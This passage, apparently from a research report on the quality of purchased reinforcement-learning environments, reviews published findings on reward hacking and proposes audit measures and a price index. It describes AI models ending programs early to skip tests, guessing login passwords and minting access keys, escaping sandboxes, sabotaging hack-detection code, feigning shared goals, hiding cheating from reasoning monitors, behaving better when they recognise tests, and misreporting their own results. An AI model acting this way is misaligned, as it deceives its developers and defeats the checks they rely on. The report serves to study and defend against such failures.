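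Longer training gives a rare hack more time to spread. Tencent's untreated run would have shown no hacking if it had stopped at 50 steps. But length alone doesn't cause hacking, as the 800-step MBPP runs show, and a late decline in performance can have other causes. Liu and colleagues' 4B model lost 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified during the 200 steps after its peak, while its training reward barely moved. They traced the decline to forgetting. The model was no longer being trained on the tasks it had mastered, and the training software went on counting them as solved.

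Whether a run goes wrong also depends partly on chance. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which ten training runs used the same model judge and differed only in their random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. If half of all runs collapse like this, a single trial run misses the problem half the time, and three trial runs miss it one time in eight.

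## What developers report from their own training

The experiments with small models show what can happen when a verifier has a loophole. Only the developers can see whether the same thing happens in the far larger training runs that produce commercial models, and they choose what to publish. Some have described their failures in detail.

### When cheating spreads beyond the task

Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known report, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in November 2025. They studied whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also changes in other ways.

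They started with a model that had been pretrained on text but had not yet gone through RL. They described possible hacks to it, either in synthetic documents it was trained on or in its instructions. Then they trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's production runs, choosing ones where the hacks worked. One hack was to end the program before the tests could fail, using an exit code that signals success. Another, which also appeared in Tencent's experiment, was to return an object that counts as equal to any value.

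The model learned to hack, and other kinds of bad behaviour increased at about the same point in training, although nothing had rewarded them. When the researchers asked the model to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear to share its developer's aims while hiding other aims.

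Three remedies worked. The first was to stop the model from hacking. The second was more varied safety training. Safety training on ordinary chats had made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The third, "inoculation prompting", was to add a line to the training instructions saying that hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts, but other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for breaking rules teaches it to break rules in general, but hacking doesn't break a rule when the instructions allow it.

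These results imply a higher h, the harm from a defective item in the formula for net useful output, because a bad programming task can damage a model's behaviour outside programming. They also imply that h depends on the buyer, since the same hackable task could do a lot of harm at one lab and much less at another that words its training instructions differently.

The study doesn't show how often vendors deliver such tasks, because MacDiarmid and colleagues picked the environments for their flaws and told the model what to look for. It does show that some hackable environments had got into Anthropic's production training, but not how many or who built them.

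Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later, similar experiment on a larger model from the company's Opus class. Anthropic trained the model on 80 real environments that models had hacked during actual training runs or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (the closed system meant to contain it) and attacked other companies' simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It behaved worse than both the same model before this training and the public Claude models that Anthropic tested. In tests with no obvious grader, however, the trained model seemed well behaved, so an ordinary safety test could have missed the change.

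Here too, every environment was hackable. A normal training mix also includes tasks that can't be hacked, and these might train the model out of some of the same habits.

### Inspection that fell behind

Anthropic's post also describes problems in its ordinary training. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to raise its score on an honesty reward by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from before it learned these habits and changed the environments.

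By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automatic monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and staff couldn't fix problems as quickly as they arrived. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and returned those to production only after repairing them.

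This strongly supports the critics' claim that volume can outpace quality control, because a developer is describing its own records. But the post places the shortage of reviewers inside the lab. It refers to environments that "we" were producing and to their "owners" within the company, and it doesn't separate purchased environments from those made in-house. The 10% is also a poor estimate of what vendors deliver. Some of the flagged environments were broken but not hackable. But all of them had already passed Anthropic's earlier checks, so the share of faulty environments on arrival could have been higher.

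Anthropic found that its reviewers had kept flawed environments in training longer by dismissing some correct warnings as false alarms, so more reviewers alone would not have solved every problem.

Anthropic later found a much higher share of faults in the training environments where a model operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports an audit of all these environments. About half either rewarded hacking or left an easy way to do it. Anthropic removed them from future runs until it could improve them.

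The audit began after staff noticed a small group of tasks that opened on a login screen without giving the model a password. The model learned to guess common passwords, such as "admin123", and in extreme cases created new access keys for itself. An honest attempt at these tasks couldn't succeed but a hack could, and those two faults do the most damage when they occur together.

Anthropic tested how far the habit had spread by showing its models login screens in environments that had not had this flaw during training. All the production models tried to guess the password every time. In about 20% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 also carried out more serious hacks of the system it was working in. In separate tests on new computer tasks, it hacked about 15% of the time.

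Anthropic, like Reflection, tries to cheat its own environments before using them. It says this screening failed because it tested the environments with older, weaker models that couldn't find some of the hacks, and because it didn't recheck old environments after improving its methods. It has since learned that a weaker model can find more of the hacks if given much more computing time and better instructions. This is useful for vendors, who can't test a task with a model that doesn't exist yet.

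The two audits' defect rates, 10% and 50%, don't show that defects became more common, because the first audit covered the whole production mix, while the second covered the most complicated kind of environment and came after Anthropic had improved its detection. A simulated office computer gives a model far more ways to exploit it than a ledger checked by one script. If a company blocks the command line, for example, the model may still be able to run code through the browser.

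### Loopholes in the developer's own software

A developer can add a loophole of its own even when the tasks it buys have no flaws. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one such case. During one of the company's large training runs, a model learned to end a program early so that some tests never ran. The flaw was in the software around the tasks, so the same trick worked on many of them. OpenAI noticed the problem with help from a second model that read the first one's written reasoning. In a later experiment, the team penalized reasoning that mentioned cheating, and the model learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

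Meta's researchers found a weakness in a language model used as a judge. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents their benchmark, Gaia2, as suitable for RL. The benchmark simulates a phone with twelve apps. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of correct actions. Items like identification numbers must match exactly. For free text, a language model checks whether the wording meets a set of criteria, because two good emails rarely use the same words.

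When Meta's team trained a model against this verifier, the model learned to put complicated strings into the text fields that overwhelmed the judge, which then approved actions that should have failed. The team added a check for this kind of text, and the exploit stopped working.

Ordinary accuracy figures would not have predicted the problem. On 450 attempts labelled by hand, the finished verifier agreed with the human verdict 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it passed were correct. A language model judging alone agreed only 72% of the time, and just 53% of the attempts it passed were correct. It follows that the language model alone accepted about a third of all wrong attempts, while the finished verifier accepted fewer than one in a hundred. But these figures measure accuracy only on the kinds of attempt in the sample. If no attempt in the sample fills an email with strange strings,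 a verifier can score 99% and still be fooled by a model that does this.

People wrote the Gaia2 scenarios, and several independent annotators checked each one. Their work could not have prevented the exploit because the weakness was in the judge. A developer that saw only the rising reward and the bad emails might well have blamed the annotators.

One way to avoid such exploits is to score answers with fixed rules instead of model judges. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this in early 2025 when it trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, explaining that reward models could be vulnerable to reward hacking in large RL runs. But this works only where a rule can recognize a right answer, as in mathematics, and is little help with tasks like writing a legal memo.

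### One model, many hacking rates

Anthropic's system card also reports how often hacking occurred during training, for every model the company has released since Claude Opus 4.6. Automatic classifiers read samples of the rollouts and flagged three kinds of behaviour:

| Measurement | Earlier Claude models | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded cheating, in a large group of programming environments | 0.12–0.44% | About 0.06% |
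| False reports about its own work, in shared environments | 0.59% for Opus 4.6, 0.16–0.30% for recent models | 0.18% |
| Misuse of passwords or keys, in a fixed set of older environments | Below 0.01% | None |
| Misuse of passwords or keys, in all its training environments | – | 0.43% |
| Guessing passwords at a login screen, in a special test | 100% | 100% |

Mythos 5.1 misuses passwords in none of its rollouts, one in 230, or all of them, depending on the row. The rate varies with whether the environment gives the model a reason and an opportunity, and the model's weights barely affect it. A company could therefore report a higher hacking rate simply because it had added more difficult environments to its training. A fixed set of old environments could show almost no hacking even while hacking was very common in the new ones.

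The first row counts a rollout only if the model tried to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials and then earned a reward for it. A model that invented a supplier for invoice 5518 and passed the hastily written script would not count, because it took nothing from outside. Claude Opus 4.8 judges the rollouts, and as an older model it could miss the cleverest cheating by a newer one.

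A small rate can also produce many rewarded hacks. In a run of 100 million rollouts, like Reflection's, 0.06% would be 60,000. Whether that is enough to teach the model a habit depends on how many of them use the same trick.

Anthropic says that the rates aren't always directly comparable, because each model trained on a different mix of environments. Still, one comparison suggests why rewarded cheating fell. On the environments that Mythos 5.1 shares with the most recent earlier models, the classifier flagged attempts to cheat in 20 to 28% of rollouts for every model. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate, at most about 30% below that of any other model in the group. Its rate of rewarded cheating, however, was half that of the next lowest model. If the environments used for the two measurements are similar, some of the improvement must come from attempts that no longer earn reward.

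That would be a point in favour of better environments. But the model apparently still attempts to hack in one rollout out of five, so a falling rate of rewarded hacks does not prove that it has become more honest.

Reward hacking also depended on opportunity in outside tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks and fewer than 1% at another. In the first set, the model could see the code that calculated its score.

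### Why a falling rate proves little about data

Barber and Denain remarked that models had become better at not hacking, but this doesn't show that training data has improved. The rate of hacking is roughly the share of tasks with a loophole, multiplied by the chance that the model finds the loophole, multiplied by the chance that it then uses it, so the rate can fall even if the share of tasks with loopholes stays the same.

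Suppose that last year 20% of tasks had a loophole, the model found one in four of them and used half of those it found. It hacked 2.5% of the time. This year a stronger model finds three in four:

| | Tasks with a loophole | Found | Used | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 20% | 25% | 50% | 2.5% |
| This year, better data | 10% | 75% | 50% | 3.75% |
| This year, worse data but better safety training | 40% | 75% | 5% | 1.5% |

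The model hacks more in the second row, where the data have improved a lot, and less in the third, where the data have got much worse.

Both possibilities are realistic. The evidence for stronger models includes Anthropic's computer-use audit, which found hacks that older models had missed in environments already in use. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, describes tricks that had not appeared in earlier models. In one, the model reran the same code until random variation gave it a fast time. Its notes included the plan to "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low".

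Capability also continues to rise quickly. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. This isn't direct evidence about cheating, but a more skilled model will probably find more of the remaining loopholes.

Anthropic attributes the improved behaviour of its models since Claude Opus 4.5 to new safety training and to changes in its training data, environments and rewards. When a company makes all these changes at once, no one can tell from the finished model how much each one contributed. But Anthropic also tested safety training separately, in the experiments that accompanied its August post, and found that it reduced reward hacking considerably. A developer can therefore lower the rate without fixing any verifiers.

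A third explanation is that models have learned to recognize tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an environment built to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53%.

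Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Closer inspection showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers its code used. Its low cheating rate had looked like a breakthrough in honesty, and peralice at first suspected that the few reported cases were grading errors. The model also exploited a flawed task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was not designed to test honesty. The experiments took a couple of days and peralice calls them very tentative, but they are a reason not to rely on test results alone.

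Anthropic's own measurements are consistent with this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit that used tools for reading a model's internal activity. A judge found evidence in 43% of the audit's conversations with Mythos 5.2 that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

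Test recognition is a weaker explanation for the low rates of rewarded cheating during training, because a model is right to suspect that it is being graded there, and cheating that the grader misses is rewarded. In long programming tasks, most of Mythos 5.1's rollouts at the start of RL already included reasoning about a grader that the instructions had not mentioned. Anthropic doesn't think most of this reasoning led to cheating.

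Experience with finished models is another check on the published rates. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved noticeably worse in practice than their system cards had suggested. It also reports that models barely seem to try on tasks whose results are very hard to check. This is one researcher's impression, but low hacking rates in programming are least informative about such hard-to-check tasks.

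### Tracing a habit to a purchase

Even a developer with all its training records can have trouble tracing the source of a model's bad behaviour. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. In August it suspected that flaws remaining in its training environments were partly responsible. The experiment with 80 hackable environments produced similar behaviour, which makes this plausible, but it can't show that the much smaller number of flaws in normal training had the same effect.

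In September, Anthropic looked more closely for the origin of one fault, Claude Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet. It examined models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series and found no definite cause. Such reasoning occurred during RL but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more safety-training environments made it rarer. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to staff and confidential records.

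The login screens were an easier case, because the reward, the missing password and the guessing all appeared in the same rollouts. Even there, knowing which task taught the habit doesn't show who was at fault. The person who wrote the task for a vendor might have forgotten to include the password. The vendor's copy of the application might have logged the user out after a certain time, or the lab's own software might have restarted it and lost the session. In all three cases, the model would see the same screen and learn the same thing. Anthropic hasn't said which happened, or whether it had bought the tasks.

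## Measurements that would show whether quality is rising

A developer can find out whether the data it buys is improving by measuring each delivery in the same way, even if it can't trace a model's bad behaviour to one purchase. A proper programme would track how many tasks are defective, how many a model can hack, what a usable task costs, how much a model learns from it, and how far the verifier's scores diverge from the correct ones during training.

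### Defects in random samples

The auditor draws tasks at random from everything a vendor delivered in a period, before the developer's filters remove any. For each task, the auditor submits wrong results to see whether any pass, and correct results that several people produced independently to see whether any fail.

**false-accept rate = tasks that pass at least one wrong result / tasks sampled**

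**false-reject rate = tasks that fail at least one correct result / tasks sampled**

A combined rate would hide shifts between false rejects and false accepts. A vendor that loosened all its scripts could have fewer false rejects but more false accepts, which would leave the total unchanged and make the tasks more dangerous.

Small samples are nearly useless for detecting a trend. Suppose the share of defective tasks falls from 10% to 7%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs this many tasks in each period:

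**n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

By this formula, detecting a fall in the defect rate from 10% to 7% takes about 1,350 tasks per period. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes only about 435, but a fall from 10% to 9% takes about 13,500. If half the defects are false accepts, their rate falls from 5% to 3.5%, and detecting that change alone takes about 2,840 tasks per period.

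Tasks that share a template or a copy of an application also share its faults, so they carry less information than unrelated tasks. If the sample includes ten tasks from each copy and the correlation between their faults is 0.1, the auditor needs 1.9 times as many tasks, or about 2,575 instead of 1,355. If each task takes an hour of expert time at $100 an hour, the sample of 1,355 costs about $135,000 per period, a small expense for a large lab.

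Inspection may also get better over time. Suppose the true defect rate falls from 10% to 7%, while better methods raise the share of defects that inspectors find from 60% to 90%. The measured rate then rises from 6.0% to 6.3%, so quality appears to decline slightly even though it has improved. To avoid this error, the auditor should keep part of every old sample and have it inspected again alongside the new one, without telling the inspectors which is which.

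Rajan describes a low-effort way to find false accepts that doesn't depend on anyone's skill at cheating. A program takes the reference solution's output and spoils it in known ways, such as adding noise, shuffling rows or cutting off the end. Rajan ran 780 spoiled outputs through the verifiers of 40 scientific tasks and found five verifiers that were too loose. One gave full marks to a table whose key values were missing. Earlier attacks by a model had hacked none of the five. The method suits ledger entries better than legal memos, because a program can't reliably make a memo wrong in a known way.

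An auditor who checks only for false accepts and false rejects could miss other faults in an environment. Wright lists simulated products with a button that the real product lacks, and rewards rounded so that a great action and a mediocre one both earn 1.

### Fixed and newest attackers

Hackability is the share of attacked tasks on which a named attacker finds at least one confirmed hack. The auditor has to hold the attacker's instructions, number of attempts and computing budget constant, and confirm that each passing solution is wrong. When Rajan's attacker couldn't see any of the reference solution, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix.

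Repeated runs show how much of a change could be due to chance. In three runs on the same 49 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 of them. Without the excerpt from the reference solution, it hacked 14, 18 and 15.

An auditor needs two attackers because the tasks and the models both change. Suppose attacker A is the best model available in the first year and attacker B the best in the second:

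| | First year's tasks | Second year's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 20% | 12% |
| Attacker B | 45% | 27% |

Each attacker finds 40% fewer hackable tasks in the second year's delivery, so the vendor's work has improved. But a developer that trains the newest model each year sees the rate of hackable tasks rise from 20% to 27%. Using the same attacker in both years measures the change in the tasks themselves, while using each year's newest model measures how well the tasks suit current models. Reporting only one of these comparisons can make the same vendor look much better or much worse.

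Companies retire their commercial models, so an auditor who needs to keep using the same attacker is safer with an open-weight model, whose files the auditor can store. Vendors may also start screening their tasks with that model. Its success rate would then fall towards zero even if other models could still hack the tasks. A second attacker that the auditor keeps secret would reveal this.

The choice of model matters too, because each has its own strengths. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games and used software to record each time a model exploited one. One model, GLM-5.1, read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of the sessions that allowed it, but opened a hidden file of answers in only 10%. The models weren't told to cheat, so the figures reflect inclination as well as skill, but they are still a reason to use several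 models as attackers.

An auditor could also plant loopholes to measure how many an attacker misses. If the attacker finds 60 of 100 planted loopholes and hacks 12% of a vendor's tasks, the true share of hackable tasks may be nearer 20%. This estimate works only if the planted loopholes are about as hard to find as the vendor's accidental ones.

### The cost of a usable task

Developers already have most of the figures for the third measure in their purchasing and inspection records:

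**usable share = tasks kept after inspection / tasks delivered**

**cost per usable task = (purchase price + inspection + repair) / tasks kept**

If a developer buys 2,000 invoice tasks at $500, spends $100 inspecting each one and keeps 1,500, a usable task costs $800.

Published figures for the share of tasks that pass quality checks come from generated tasks rather than purchased ones. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a paper on generating environments, compared methods that produced 194 to 210 task folders for every 100 that passed verification. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) filtered TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 command-line environments. They found at least one quality problem in more than 60% of the environments and kept about 3,500.

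Such shares depend heavily on the filter. Yao and colleagues' first filter compared each environment with a list of criteria without running it, and they acknowledge that it accepts some bad environments and rejects some good ones. The second removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice. A stronger model would let more tasks through, even if the tasks were the same. To measure a trend, a developer would need to apply last year's acceptance rules to this year's delivery, even if it no longer uses those rules for buying.

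### What a batch teaches

*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) points out that the usual checks establish whether each environment is valid, but not whether the whole pool is good for training. A batch that passes them can therefore still be a poor purchase. For example, two thousand flawless copies of invoice 5518 would pass every check despite having no variety.

*When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) directly tested whether more accurate labels produce better classifiers. It compared five methods of selecting machine-written examples for classifying news and opinions in four African languages. As judged by a model, the most accurate method had 90% of its labels correct, against 77% for taking the first examples generated. Yet the classifiers trained on its selection did no better. Across the eight combinations of task and language,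 the average rank correlation between label accuracy and the classifier's score was 0.04.

The study is small, with 64 selected examples per case and one random seed. In three of the eight cases, nearly every method gave the same result, and without those three the average correlation rises to 0.50. The study shows that the two rankings can disagree, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

The direct test is a randomized comparison. The developer sets up training runs with the same starting model, settings and computing budget, and randomly assigns each run a batch from one of two vendors. The developer then evaluates the resulting models on tests that neither vendor wrote.

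**training value = average gain with the batch − average gain with the comparison batch**

Random assignment is important because a lab may give its hardest jobs to its best vendor, whose tasks would then look worse than they are.

Training results vary even when nothing but the random seed changes. To detect a difference of Δ when the standard deviation between runs is σ, a developer needs about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² runs per group. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) works through a case in which σ is about five percentage points, so detecting a difference of five points takes 16 runs per group, three points takes 44, and two points takes about 99. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a σ of 4.4 points for a model with 35 billion parameters, and the variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any data change the researchers tried.

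*MLToolBench* (2026) found less noise in another 35-billion-parameter model, with a standard deviation of only one point across three RL runs. If that estimate is right, four runs per group might detect a difference of two points. But with only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from about 0.5 to 6 points, so a developer should measure its own variation before comparing vendors.

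Cost is the main obstacle. By Mechanize's estimate of computing costs, 32 runs over 2,000 tasks would cost about $31 million. A developer could spread that cost over many vendors. With ten batches, it could include each batch in a random half of the 32 runs, so every run would provide evidence about all ten. At Verma's level of noise, this design could detect a five-point effect for each vendor, as long as the batches don't strongly affect one another's value.

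Smaller batches of environments are cheaper but tend to produce smaller gains. *Envs-FORGE* compares its methods using 100 environments each. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a collection of computer-use tasks, found RL prohibitively expensive for comparing sets of environments. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the tasks, and smaller models were trained to imitate its successful attempts. This tests whether the tasks contain something worth learning, but it hardly tests the verifier, because the smaller models never get a chance to search for its weaknesses.

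### The score-to-truth gap

The fifth measure looks for those weaknesses while training is under way:

**gap at step t = average verifier score − average independently checked score**

The independent check could be a fuller set of tests or an expert's review. It must play no part in training, or the model may learn to exploit it too.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained copies of one model against different imperfect verifiers and scored every rollout with an exact check. Against one verifier, the reported score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, leaving a gap of 0.273 between them. A copy trained against a model judge ended with a gap of 0.036 and a true score of 0.865, close to the 0.871 from training on the exact reward.

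Moya and colleagues measured the same thing in a tiny experiment, starting with a model that already passed mostly by hacking. After only 320 sampled responses, the acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The gap between them grew from 39 to 97 percentage points.

The gap equals the share of false accepts minus the share of false rejects, so a gap of zero can be misleading. If each share is 10% of all attempts, the gap is zero even though 20% of attempts were misjudged. The developer should record both shares and give more weight to their growth than to their starting level.

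Most professional work has no exact check. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use three leading models as a reference panel and calculate an exploitation rate:

**exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that all three judges reject / newly credited criteria**

The rate of wrong credit is the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject, with each criterion weighted as in the rubric. A criterion is newly credited if the training verifier marked it as met at this checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The rate rose from 63% to 75% with a weak verifier on science questions, but stayed between 19% and 28% with a stronger verifier. The true rate is probably higher, because this measure requires all three judges to agree. The judges can also all miss the same error, and they miss anything the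 rubric leaves out.

Calling three judges for every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no judge. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. If training is teaching the model what the rubric requires, the probabilities with and without the rubric should move closer together. In four runs, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and showed roughly when the model stopped improving. It could save money between full checks, but four runs with one small model are too few to justify replacing those checks.

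### From five measures to one price

Net useful output is N[qv − (1 − q)h], where N is the number of items, q is the share that are sound, v is the value of a sound item, and h is the harm from a defective one. Delivery records give N, and the random samples give q. The training comparisons can give both v and h if the developer tests the same tasks with different shares of defects.

Suppose a batch of 1,000 tasks raises a held-out score by 7 points when 90% of the tasks are sound. With some of the repairs undone, so that only 70% are sound, it raises the score by 1 point. The two results give

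**0.9v − 0.1h = 7**

**0.7v − 0.3h = 1**

so v is 10 points per thousand sound tasks and h is 20 points per thousand defective ones. Separate comparisons for false accepts and false rejects would give each its own h. Hackability and the score-to-truth gap would then show whether h is likely to grow with a stronger model or a longer run.

Such estimates depend on what the developer holds equal. When Yao and colleagues trained models on their filtered quarter of TMax, the gains from RL were on average 106% larger on one outside benchmark, and 30% larger on another, than TMax's creators had reported for the full set. If the filter was perfect and kept 30% of the tasks, and the 106% is exact, the sign of h depends on what determines a set's value. If the value depends on how many different tasks the set contains, h is about 0.22 times v, so the discarded tasks did harm. If it depends on the number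 of attempts, and the runs were equally long, h is about −0.26 times v, so the discarded tasks were useful, but less so than the sound ones. The two sets of runs also used somewhat different computing set-ups and were not randomly assigned.

Dividing total cost by net useful output gives a price that takes quality into account. An index sets that price to 100 in the first year:

**index = 100 × cost per useful unit this year / cost per useful unit in the first year**

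The index needs a good measure of quality, as *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows with prices for using AI models. An index that followed the price of each existing model fell by only about 7% a year. Zhu's main index, which estimates what buyers pay for a given level of capability, fell by about 40% a year, with a wide margin of error. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more for a similar price.

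This problem is worse for data, because a vendor rarely sells the same task year after year. An economist could instead use regression to estimate how prices change for tasks with the same measured quality, field, difficulty and exclusivity. The regression has to include exclusivity because it alone can multiply a price by four or five.

Zhu also found that dropping six benchmarks that might have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998) but substantially reduced the estimated fall in prices under two of the three methods. So a test of training data can rank vendors correctly and still give a badly wrong estimate of how much better this year's tasks are.

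### More tasks, higher pay, less for the money

In this invented market, volume and pay both rise:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert pay per hour | $80 | $110 |
| Tasks delivered | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Price per task | $800 | $1,000 |
| Inspection cost per task | $100 | $150 |
| Total cost | $9.0 million | $28.75 million |
| Tasks kept after inspection | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Kept tasks with an undetected defect | 3% | 5% |
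| Net useful output (v = 1, h = 2) | 7,280 | 13,600 |
| Cost per useful unit | $1,236 | $2,114 |
| Quality-adjusted price index | 100 | 171 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise better-paid experts and two and a half times the volume. The developer gets twice as many usable tasks but pays more than three times as much, so usable tasks per dollar fall by 37%. Undetected defects make the quality-adjusted result slightly worse.

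The conclusion depends on the assumption that a sound task is as useful for training in the second year as in the first. Better-paid experts may write more valuable tasks, and if each sound task were worth about 64% more, the price index would still be 100. Only the training comparisons could show how much the value of a sound task changed.

### A higher defect rate with better work

In a second invented market, the developer starts ordering harder tasks:

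| | Year 1 tasks | Defective | Year 2 tasks | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 4% | 4,000 | 3% |
| Hard | 2,000 | 20% | 6,000 | 16% |
| All | 10,000 | 7.2% | 10,000 | 10.8% |

The overall defect rate rises by half, even though the vendor makes fewer mistakes on both kinds of task. If the second year's order had contained the same mix of tasks as the first year's, 5.6% of them would have been defective. Statisticians call this adjustment standardization, and comparing vendors fairly requires it too.

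The time a skilled person needs to complete a task is a better measure of its difficulty than how often models fail it, because broken verifiers also cause failures. The auditor also needs to adjust hacking rates for difficulty. In Roth and colleagues' games, most models hacked more often as the puzzles got harder, even though the same kinds of loophole were available at every level.

The developer still has to deal with 1,080 defective tasks instead of 720. Whether ordering harder tasks was worth it depends on how much more a model learns from a sound hard task than from a sound easier one.

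### Cheaper stand-ins

Because full measurement is expensive, buyers rely on substitutes. Reviewer agreement is one of the cheapest, but it can be high even when the reviewers aren't looking closely. If two reviewers each approve 97% of tasks at random, they agree 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would be zero here. But kappa can't detect a mistake that both reviewers make, and reviewers who consult the same chatbot may share many mistakes.

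Credentials show what an expert is capable of before the work begins. *Minding the Data Quality Gap* notes that they are easy to exaggerate and don't control what the expert does afterwards. They are also weak evidence of skill at writing verifiers. Experts wrote Humanity's Last Exam, yet around a quarter of its questions seem to have been faulty.

A low pass rate can mean that a task is difficult, impossible or broken. Cai says difficult tasks are easy to create and that buyers should look for tasks on which a model can improve. If pass@1 is near zero but pass@30 is 30%, the model occasionally succeeds, and training can reinforce those successes. If even pass@200 is zero, Cai says, "you have built a benchmark, not a training target". This is a useful filter, but pass@k counts whatever the verifier accepts, so a task that the model can solve only by hacking could also pass it.

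Rajan's environment quality score combines several checks into one number:

**score = 0.35V + 0.30(1 − H) + 0.20F + 0.15D**

V measures how well the verifier separates good solutions from bad ones, and H is the share of attempted exploits that pass. F measures how well a model judge agrees with the results of running the code, and D reflects whether different models can learn from the task. Tasks scoring above 0.70 are ready to use, those from 0.40 to 0.70 need repair, and those below 0.40 should be discarded.

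In any weighted average, strengths can hide a fatal weakness. A task that accepts 90% of exploits but is otherwise perfect scores 0.73 and counts as ready. The score can also rise without a real repair. In one of Rajan's experiments, the average for 11 tasks rose from 0.570 to 0.816 and ten moved into the top group, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan chose the weights in advance rather than fitting them to training results, and uses the score only to decide which tasks to repair.

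### Learnable structure

*Minding the Data Quality Gap* proposes a more ambitious substitute called epiplexity, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. It measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A dataset can be described in two parts, a model that captures its patterns and the details that the model can't predict. Epiplexity is the length of the model that makes the two parts shortest in total, among all the models that a given computing budget allows. The length of the second part is the data's random content.

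In practice, researchers can estimate it by training a small model and adding up how much its predictions improve:

**epiplexity ≈ sum over training tokens of (loss when the model first saw the token − loss under the final model)**

The loss is the number of bits the model needs to encode a token. If it averages 5 bits over the first million tokens, 4 over the second million and 3 from then on, the estimate is the total number of bits above that final level of 3, which is 2 million plus 1 million, or 3 million bits. Random passwords score close to zero because the loss never falls. So does "010101…", because the model learns the pattern almost at once.

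Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games written in two ways. Epiplexity was higher when the final board came before the moves. Models trained on that version solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were better at judging who was ahead. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses epiplexity to choose and generate training data, and gets better results than earlier methods.

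But Finzi and colleagues warn that the structure may be the wrong thing to learn. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) demonstrates this with two artificial datasets. One had elaborate background patterns and a rare clue to a question the model would later face, while the other had simple patterns and a frequent clue. A related measure of learnable structure ranked the first dataset higher in all three runs, but models trained on the second did better on the later question in two of them. Li designed the data to produce this conflict, so the experiment doesn't show how often it occurs in practice.

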